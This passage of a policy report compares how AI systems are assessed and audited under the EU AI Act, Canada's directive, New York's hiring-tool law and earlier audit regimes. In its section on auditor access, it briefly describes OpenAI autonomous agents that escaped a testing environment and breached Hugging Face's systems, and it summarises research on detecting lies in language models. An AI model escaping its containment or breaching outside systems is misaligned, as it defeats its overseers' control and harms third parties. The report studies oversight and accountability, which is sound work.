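Reviewers should have access to the model where possible. If the department removes identifying details from the data, it should agree with the reviewer on whether the remaining data is enough for a proper review. For example, removing postcodes from the housing tool's data would protect applicants' privacy but could make it impossible to check whether a postcode acts as a proxy for ethnic origin.

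The reviewer assesses the evidence but does not necessarily reproduce the system's outputs. A competent reviewer could notice that a test report gives no figures for applicants with irregular earnings. Finding a mistake in the figures might mean running the tool again, which neither the directive's 2023 text nor the guide requires the reviewer to do.

The reviewer's first task is to check the Algorithmic Impact Assessment against the supporting evidence. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has discussed and corrected them.

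This check could raise the housing tool's impact level. In the earlier example, a mitigation score of 62 reduced the tool from Level III to Level II. Suppose the reviewer finds that the department claimed two of those points for a procedure it never introduced. The score falls to 60, the tool loses its 15% deduction, and it returns to Level III. An officer must then make the final decision on every application. The reviewer cannot impose this result, but the directive requires it once the department corrects the form.

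If a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, peer review can't correct the error because no reviewer sees the assessment. Departments therefore face the least outside scrutiny at the level where an optimistic score saves them the most work. A brief outside check of a random sample of Level I assessments would provide the missing scrutiny at little cost.

### From the report to publication

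The final report must name the reviewers, their affiliations and the version of the model they reviewed. It must also confirm the impact level or identify what is wrong with it, and divide the findings into major and minor issues. Major issues raise serious doubts about the validity or quality of the project and often require substantial changes before launch.

For the housing tool, a major issue might be that the department tested only finished files, so its miss rate left out applicants who first send incomplete ones. The reviewer could recommend running the tool silently for three months. A minor issue might be that the report gave error rates without the number of cases. The department could agree to add the number of cases but reject the silent run, though the guide says its response should explain why.

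The report and the response go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers them before the system goes live. The department must then publish the report on the Open Government Portal in English and French before launch, but the guide only encourages it to publish the response as well. Without the response, a reader may learn that a reviewer found a serious fault but not whether the department corrected it.

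A department may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, but it must clearly justify doing so. The department writes the summary in consultation with the reviewer, who has a duty of confidentiality and may not be free to publicly correct a misleading summary. A better rule would require the reviewer to approve the summary, or at least allow the reviewer to publish a short note of disagreement.

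The guide's process ends with publication. The department must monitor the system afterwards, but the reviewer doesn't check whether the department carried out the recommendations.

### The two kinds of reviewer compared

| | EU notified body under Annex VII | Canadian peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the reviewer is qualified | National authority | Department |
| Who chooses the reviewer | Usually the provider | Department |
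| Who pays | Provider | Department, if there is a fee |
| Access to data | Legal right to the data sets it needs | Department supplies the data, sometimes without identifying details |
| Access to the model | Last resort, after a reasoned request | Where possible |
| Reviewer's own tests | Compulsory if the provider's are inadequate | Optional |
| Power to stop a launch | Can refuse the certificate | Can only advise |
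| What the public sees | Certificate, unless the system is in a non-public register | Full review or summary |
| Checks after launch | Periodic audits | None in the guide |

Under both the EU AI Act and the Canadian directive, the organisation under review can usually choose its reviewer. A notified body is better protected against pressure because it needs official designation and can't sell advice to its clients. A university researcher who reviews one Canadian system may depend less on repeat business than a certification company does, but a consultant who hopes for more government contracts may depend on it more.

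The greatest difference between notified bodies and Canadian peer reviewers is their power over a launch. A biometric provider that needs a certificate can't lawfully sell its system until a notified body issues one. A Canadian department can proceed despite its reviewer's objections if the responsible officials approve. At Level IV, however, the Treasury Board could read the reviews and withhold its own approval.

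Canadian reviews are more useful to the public than EU assessments. For a biometric system in the EU's public register, a reader can see the certificate but not the notified body's full assessment, which may contain trade secrets. A Canadian report can show which tests the reviewer examined and which faults remained. An applicant's lawyer could use this to question a decision, and another department could use it to avoid the same faults.

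The EU could publish a summary of each assessment without revealing source code, and Canada could block a launch until the department has resolved every major issue or obtained approval from someone outside the programme. Neither change would affect which systems need outside assessment. The European housing tool would still not need it, and neither would a Canadian one at Level I.

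## Self-assessment or independent audit: the arguments and the evidence

In 2021 the European Commission proposed that providers assess their own systems for almost all the uses in Annex III. It argued in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), reproduced by EU Monitor, that regulation of AI was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. The Commission thought thorough internal checks, backed by strong enforcement afterwards, would be a reasonable solution.

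The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected within two months. In a joint opinion, they said that third parties should always assess high-risk systems before launch (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks and for verifiable criteria to replace vague concepts. If Corporate Europe Observatory is right that large technology companies dominate the standards committee's drafting, a provider that assesses itself will measure its work against rules that its own industry wrote.

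### What the provider knows and what it stands to lose

The housing company's engineers know which old files they trained the tool on, which payslip formats those files lacked and why they set the decision threshold at 60. An outside assessor might need weeks to learn this. But knowing the system doesn't help much when the whole team shares a wrong assumption. Engineers who built the tool on finished files may well test it on finished files too. An outsider could find that mistake by asking what an application looks like on the day it arrives.

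Speed is a better argument for self-assessment. If a company releases a new version every month and each one needs a three-month outside assessment, agencies will keep using versions with known faults. But an assessor doesn't have to examine every release. The AI Act already lets providers define permitted changes in advance, so an assessor could approve the test plan once and check later that the company followed it.

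The main objection to self-assessment is that the company earns nothing from the tool until it launches, while a bad launch harms applicants, who could lose their homes, rather than the people who approved it. Even an honest manager can be tempted to relax the criteria when the tool narrowly fails a test.

The Commission relied on penalties to counter this temptation, and their effect depends on the chance of detection. Suppose the company has a turnover of €10 million and saves €90,000 by reusing old decisions instead of paying officers to review 4,500 applications afresh. The AI Act caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the two, here €300,000. If the chance of detection is one in 100, the expected fine is at most €3,000. Detection would have to be more than 30% likely for the expected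 fine to exceed the saving. A withdrawal order or lost customers could cost the company more than the fine, but those also depend on detection, and a fine would not return an evicted family to its home.

### Too few assessors

The shortage of assessors is the Commission's most practical argument, and medical devices show what can happen when a law requires more assessments than assessors can complete on time. Stricter EU rules took effect in May 2021 and required manufacturers to obtain new certificates even for many devices already on sale. By October 2022, according to European Commission figures, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

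These figures show a backlog, not the length of a typical assessment, and they don't distinguish delays caused by slow assessors from delays caused by manufacturers applying late. Still, compulsory outside assessment for all of Annex III would probably produce a similar queue, since the EU may not yet have any notified bodies designated under the AI Act. The risk of a queue is a reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, for instance by starting with systems used for public benefits. It is a weaker reason never to require it, because certification companies won't train assessors for work that the law doesn't require.

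### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether outside auditors tell the truth comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, although the rules included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

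Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than the estimated cost of a proper audit.
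- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of all readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

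| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some false reports remained, as the second row of the table suggests. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

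Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

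The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that paying for accuracy works. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other, since higher pay achieves little if a plant can still secretly bribe the auditor, and back-checks are weaker when a lenient auditor can expect more business.

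### The PIP breast implants

Auditors in Gujarat often invented their results, but an auditor can also visit regularly and still miss a fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled implants with a cheap homemade gel instead of the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company that PIP had appointed as its notified body, carried out 13 checks on PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured. Estimates of the number of women affected range from 300,000, in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), to 400,000.

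Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law on medical devices required. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) found that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once a notified body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

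French courts then had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had had such evidence. In 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its checks. The court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women but dismissed the claims of some 6,200 others for lack of evidence. The Cour d'appel (2021) explained that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. If TÜV Rheinland had noticed this, it should have carried out surprise inspections, which would have exposed the gel that PIP hid during the annual visits.

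France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, was harsher. It found in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that the accounts open to the auditors showed no purchases of approved gel in 2004, and that the auditors had played down the faults they recorded and grown steadily closer to the company. In a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that an audit in November 2004 should have picked up the discrepancy. TÜV's lawyer replied that PIP had committed the deception, and a French court had convicted PIP's founder of defrauding TÜV as well as customers.

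TÜV Rheinland was an outside organisation with official status and access to the accounts, but its auditors failed to act on a comparison of two numbers. An auditor of the housing tool could make similar comparisons. If the company reports that two officers each spent 20 minutes on 4,500 applications, the officers' payroll records should show about 3,000 hours of work. The EU's current medical-device rules require at least one unannounced audit every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but not unannounced ones.

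The case also complicates the argument that outside audit builds public trust. The French judges noted that the CE marking on the implants had inspired confidence among users, including women outside the EU. An outside certificate can make a bad product more dangerous because surgeons and patients stop looking for faults themselves.

### What an AI auditor needs to see

Companies often resist giving auditors access to the inside of a model, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had.

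In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, if the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. Seeing the model's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

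The results were different when the auditor had to detect cheating, where the company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 on the area under the curve, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. With access to all the internal layers, the score rose to about 0.69 on average. Access helped because faking all the calculations that led to an answer would be harder than changing the answer itself.

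The models in these two tasks had only five input features, so the exact figures won't apply to a benefits tool, but the pattern is still useful. To compare miss rates between groups, an auditor of the housing tool needs plenty of applications with reliable correct answers more than it needs the source code. The auditor also has to know that the tool's answers came from the version the agency uses. If the company runs the auditor's files on its own servers and emails back a spreadsheet, the auditor has to take this on trust. The agency could solve this cheaply by running the files on its installed copy while the auditor watches. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly argues that even a full view of a model's internals is not enough if nobody has confirmed that the material is genuine.

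Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection in four large language models. An auditor with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. More access sometimes lowered scores on new kinds of lies, possibly because the auditor had learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor's report that a chatbot passed a lie-detection test is therefore weak evidence about kinds of lies the test did not cover.

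In practice, access can be much narrower than in these experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 outside investigation into how autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A notified body under Annex VII would have stronger rights than these researchers had.

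### Who pays AI auditors, and whether they would agree

*Who Audits Whom* grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the next is review by a second team under the same management. Above that is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. The highest grade is review by an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. A notified body has such rights, but the provider usually chooses and pays it, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

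Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even external auditors may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. For audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, they propose safeguards borrowed from other kinds of audit: auditors would disclose financial ties in a public register, staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and auditors would face limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors falsified reports even though they also faced limits on their relationships with clients and could lose their licences. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company is likely to do more to keep audits honest.

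An auditor can be financially independent and still miss the same faults as the company. This is a particular risk if the auditor uses AI. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the company's own tests miss a fault, $p_B$ the probability that the auditor misses it, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The probability that both miss it is

$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If a company's self-assessment and an outside audit each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults escape both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% do. If it is 1, the audit finds nothing that the company overlooked. When the company and the auditor use the same language model to read payslips, for example, both may accept weekly wages that the model has recorded as monthly. Having an officer read 50 of the original payslips would be a more useful check than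 a second AI system built on that model.

Honest auditors may also reach different conclusions about the same tool. In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, an auditor who compared miss rates would report equal treatment, while one who compared approval rates would report a gap of 36 percentage points. A company that knew each auditor's preferred measure could get the result it wanted by choosing the right auditor. The measures therefore need to be set before the company or an authority chooses the auditor.

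The same method doesn't work equally well on every model. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, with access only to a model's written replies, scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. If a rule gives every auditor the same access, that access could be enough to audit one product but not another.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial covered small and medium-sized plants in one state, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But an AI auditor who depends on the provider for work has the same conflict of interest, because the auditor has a reason to find that the provider's system passes.

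The AI Act lacks two conditions that helped in Gujarat. Gujarat had a numerical particulate limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a back-check could show that an auditor's report was false. Without an agreed miss rate for the housing tool, a lenient auditor can accept the provider's argument that 8% is appropriate without falsifying anything. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on violations. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the trial. No authority has such a record under the AI Act's high-risk rules, and assigning auditors at random would not create one.

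An AI system is easier to check than chimney emissions in one respect. The typical back-check in Gujarat took place 10 days after the auditor's visit, and emissions could have changed in between. A fixed version of the housing tool should give the same application the same score every time, so a second tester can repeat the first one's work exactly.

Who selects and pays the auditor, and whether anyone repeats the work, therefore matter more than whether the auditor is external. An external auditor whom the provider picks and nobody checks could add very little to an honest self-assessment. The EU's arrangement for systems that the AI Office supervises is only a partial improvement, because the provider still pays the notified body directly. Funding the assessments through a levy on all providers would end that direct payment.

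Back-checks could also improve self-assessment without a new certification industry. A market surveillance authority could pick providers at random and have two officers each decide 500 of the old test applications again. At 20 minutes per application and €30 an hour, each check would cost about €10,000. About 300 of the applicants would be eligible. The housing tool would miss about 12 of them if its true miss rate were 4%, as the company reported, and about 36 if it were 12%. A sample of this size couldn't reliably distinguish 4% from 5%, but it would expose a provider that had tested only finished files or made up its results.

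## Whether required assessments are carried out and enforced

No authority has yet had to deal with a missing conformity assessment, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The AI Act's enforcement rules already set out what an authority could do. Suppose a family complains that the housing tool left them in the queue until they were evicted, and the market surveillance authority asks the company for its file.

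### What an EU authority can demand to see

The provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its work. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, the provider can give this access remotely, for instance through a programming interface. The authority could therefore recalculate the miss rate from the provider's own test cases.

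Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authority can measure a miss rate without the code, so the company could refuse a request made only for that purpose. If the tool gave the same application two different scores and neither the logs nor further tests explained why, the company would have few grounds to refuse.

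The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 also lets authorities inspect premises unannounced, obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart. An inspector could pose as a buyer of the housing tool for a small town, then test the copy that the company supplies. The company could not prepare a special version for the inspection.

The authority responsible for checking an AI system depends on how the system is used. Financial supervisors generally check AI that banks use in their regulated services. For AI used in policing, migration and the courts, member states must choose data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

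### Correction, withdrawal and recall

The AI Act treats missing paperwork separately from a system that endangers people.

| What the authority finds | What it can do |
|---|---|
| No CE marking, declaration of conformity, registration or technical documentation | Order the provider to supply it, and restrict or withdraw the system if the provider does not |
| A system that breaches the Act and puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Order correction, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days at most |
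| A system that meets the requirements but still presents a risk | Order the provider to remove the risk |
| A high-risk system that the provider wrongly declared exempt | Reclassify it and order compliance |

If a provider ignores an order, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. If other countries also use a reclassified system, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 80*.

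Withdrawal can also harm the people it is meant to protect. With a decision threshold of 60, the housing tool automatically approves 59,600 applications a year. If the authority withdrew the tool, officers would have to handle all of these, and the queue would grow much longer if the agency had already dismissed half its officers. Unless the tool's errors were worse than the delay, the authority might do better to order the agency to change the threshold, or to give it time to rehire.

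### Fines, and who can escape them

The Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For small companies the maximum is again the lower of the two, so the housing company, with a turnover of €10 million, would risk at most €100,000 for a false test report.

Each EU member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so an agency that builds its own tool and skips the assessment could face an order to stop but no fine. A fine would come out of the same public budget that pays for benefits, which is a reasonable argument for relying on orders. But an order works only if the authority is willing to act against another part of the state.

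The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a fuller set of penalties for the systems it supervises. The Office can impose fines for breaches of any provision that applies to those systems, even if the provision is not on the Act's general list of finable breaches. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company cooperates. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that is about €1,370 a day. The amendment also lets the Office close a case without a fine if the company offers binding commitments, and requires it to publish its decisions with the names of the parties.

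This partly closes the gap in penalties for a missing fundamental rights impact assessment, which is not on the general list of penalties. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same corporate group as the provider. So an agency that buys its housing tool from a software company remains under national supervision, and the fine for skipping the assessment still depends on national rules.

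*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft of the official assessment template in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will soon have less excuse for an incomplete assessment, and a common format should at least let authorities notice blank answers quickly.

### Complaints and equality bodies

Anyone who has reason to think someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the person no right to a ruling within a fixed time. The Commission already runs an online complaint tool for systems under the AI Office, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

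Equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights have stronger powers. An equality body that suspected the housing tool of disadvantaging disabled applicants could ask for the test results for that group. If the documents were not enough to show whether it did, the body could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

The amendment changed how these bodies get documents. Under the original Article 77, they could request and access documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now send requests under the Act to that authority, which obtains the material from the company where necessary and must act "without undue delay". This saves a company from answering several bodies separately. But an equality body can't use this power in a country that has no market surveillance authority, although it keeps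 any powers it has under other laws.

### How many countries have an authority

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website about the Act, counted how many had done so by 17 June 2026.

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
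| Only one authority, or a bill or announcement (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

All 27 EU member states had named their fundamental rights bodies. The number ranged from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain. In at least six countries, these bodies had nobody to send their requests to.

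The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives a different count, reporting that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026. The count of nine is also uncertain because sources disagree about Denmark. A Danish law designating three authorities took effect in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's rules, which would explain the difference.

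Several of the 12 countries in the middle group had bills before parliament in June, so the number of designated authorities has probably risen. The Commission can also open an infringement procedure against a member state, as it warned in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

Authorities that have been designated may still lack the staff to enforce the Act. The New York Times found in September 2026 that limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement, and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That unit deals mainly with the most capable general-purpose models, so we can infer little from its size about who will check benefits tools.

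### What happens to a Canadian department

A Canadian department that launches a tool without an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is accountable to the Treasury Board. The 2023 directive refers to a general compliance framework that sets out separate consequences for institutions and individual officials. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting this reference because a broader policy already covers the subject, so departments could still have faced consequences after the deletion.

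The Secretariat's more important proposals were meant to "increase and verify departmental compliance". Each department would submit a signed summary before launching a system, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. The government's chief information officer would monitor compliance and could recommend actions to departments but not order them. A missing summary would be easier to spot than a missing Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but only if the Secretariat already knew that the system existed.

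A case from 2021 shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. The Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used two AI services to recruit executives without completing an AIA. But the directive did not cover decisions about the government's own staff until the 2023 amendments, so the department could argue that it had broken no binding requirement.

Applicants would find it difficult to succeed in court because Canadian courts do not generally treat an internal directive as law that an individual can enforce. An applicant could instead rely on *legitimate expectation*, the principle that a public body should follow a procedure it has clearly promised. In *Agraira v. Canada* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published guidelines can create such an expectation. A refused housing applicant could argue that the directive promises an AIA before launch.

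The principle protects only procedure. Even if this argument succeeded, the court could send the application back for a new decision, but it couldn't award the benefit on the ground that an AIA was missing. The department would reply that the directive is addressed to officials and contains no promise to applicants, or that an officer decided the case fairly anyway. The Chinook judgment did not settle the point.

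### Counting the missing Canadian assessments

One way to measure compliance is to compare published AIAs with the systems in use. In April 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario released the Tracking Automated Government register, compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. It listed 303 tools, about 95% of them federal. Around that time, the Open Government Portal had only 18 AIAs.

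This comparison suggests that departments assessed about 6% of their tools, but that share is weak evidence of compliance because the register includes tools that the directive doesn't cover. Examples are older systems that departments have not significantly modified and software that makes no decisions about clients. The register can also include abandoned projects. The 18 assessments could mean full compliance if only 18 of the roughly 288 federal tools needed an AIA, but the rate would be at most 25% if 72 needed one.

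The government's own AI register, first published in November 2025, is larger, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. It has the same problem because it covers AI in general, so each official list can correctly omit systems that appear on the other. For example, a program that translates internal emails may belong in the register without needing an AIA. The register may also leave out a simple scoring formula for benefits that needs an AIA, because the formula doesn't count as AI.

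A reliable count would have to check each system individually. For each one, the register could require the department to link to an AIA or state why the directive doesn't apply, such as "in use since 2018, not modified", so that outsiders could dispute the reason. As long as a blank can mean either "not required" or "not done", adding more systems to the register won't reveal the compliance rate.

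Even a complete set of AIAs would not show how well the assessments were done. A department that answers "yes" to a question about testing for bias gets the same points whether it tested 60 cases or 6,000. A reader needs the test report to judge whether the test was adequate.

### New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, comes closer to the independent audits that critics want from the EU. It allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

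The auditor's main measure is the *impact ratio*, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so may break discrimination law.

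The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. City rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

A small change in the weights can therefore remove the duty to audit. If an employer gives 50% of the weight to the tool's score, 30% to an interview and 20% to experience, the law applies. If it gives the score and the interview 40% each, the score no longer outweighs every other factor, and the employer can conclude that it needs no audit, even though candidates with low scores may still have almost no chance of being hired. The EU classification is harder to avoid in this way, because a recruitment tool that profiles candidates is high-risk whatever weight the employer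 gives its score.

#### What investigators found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, searching as a job applicant would.

| Document | Employers that had posted it | Share of the 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | 18 | 4.6% |
| Notice to candidates | 13 | 3.3% |

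An employer may have no audit report because it uses no automated tool, because it has decided that the definition doesn't cover its tool, or because it is breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because finding no report does not prove a breach.

The compliance rate could be very high or very low, depending on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If only 20 did, 18 reports would mean that 90% of them had published an audit, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Checking more websites would not narrow this range, because it would not show how many employers the law covers. Investigators would need information from inside the companies, such as contracts with software vendors and instructions to recruiters.

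The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have treated the groups similarly, but an employer with a poor result could also have stopped using its tool, changed the weights or not published the audit. The published audits may therefore cover an unusually favourable sample of the tools in use.

#### What auditors and the state comptroller reported

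*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, also concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble obtaining data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law left key terms vague, so auditors, vendors and employers decided in practice what it required. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they help explain why a legal duty to hire an independent auditor produced so few public reports.

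*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators sent about three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential cases because the auditors also had to judge from incomplete information whether the law applied. Still, a difference this large suggests that the department's checks were poor.

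Low fines don't fully explain the weak enforcement. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe almost $550,000. That penalty is little deterrent unless someone establishes that the employer uses such a tool.

Complaints are a poor way to find out whether employers comply. A candidate who receives no notice usually doesn't know that software rejected the application, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint. EU authorities could repeat the mistake of relying on complaints with private employers, which don't have to register the high-risk tools they use. But providers must register their products, and an authority can ask them who bought each one, then inspect a random sample of those customers.

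## Whether assessments change systems and decisions

A department can complete every form on time and still launch the tool exactly as planned. Finding out whether an assessment made a difference requires working out what the department would have done without it.

### Four possible effects

An assessment might lead an organisation to drop a system, redesign it or use it differently. It might also achieve the rules' purpose of improving outcomes for the people affected, but each of these effects needs separate evidence.

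| Possible effect | Example from the housing agency | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation drops the system | The agency gives up automatic approval | Similar proposals that needed no assessment |
| It redesigns the system | The company retrains the tool on incomplete applications | Dated versions from before and after the assessment, and changes to unassessed tools over the same period |
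| It uses the system differently | Officers open files with eviction notices first | Officers' work at agencies with and without an assessment |
| People fare better | Fewer eligible families lose their homes | Applicants under each arrangement, ideally assigned at random |

One effect can occur without the others. Suppose an assessment leads the housing company to redesign its tool, and the miss rate falls from 6% to 4%. The number of eligible applicants who wait for an officer then falls from 3,600 a year to 2,400. If one in 100 of them is evicted, evictions fall from 36 to 24. But if the agency responds by dismissing officers, and the longer queue doubles that risk, evictions rise to 48. Comparing only the two versions of the tool would miss this increase.

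*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues for measuring a system's full effects where an organisation uses it, because a prediction becomes an intervention once it influences decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that even a perfect prediction changes nothing if officials ignore it. It also describes a study of HB463, a Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk score. Judges became more lenient overall, but the scores had little or no effect on their decisions about high-risk defendants or Black defendants.

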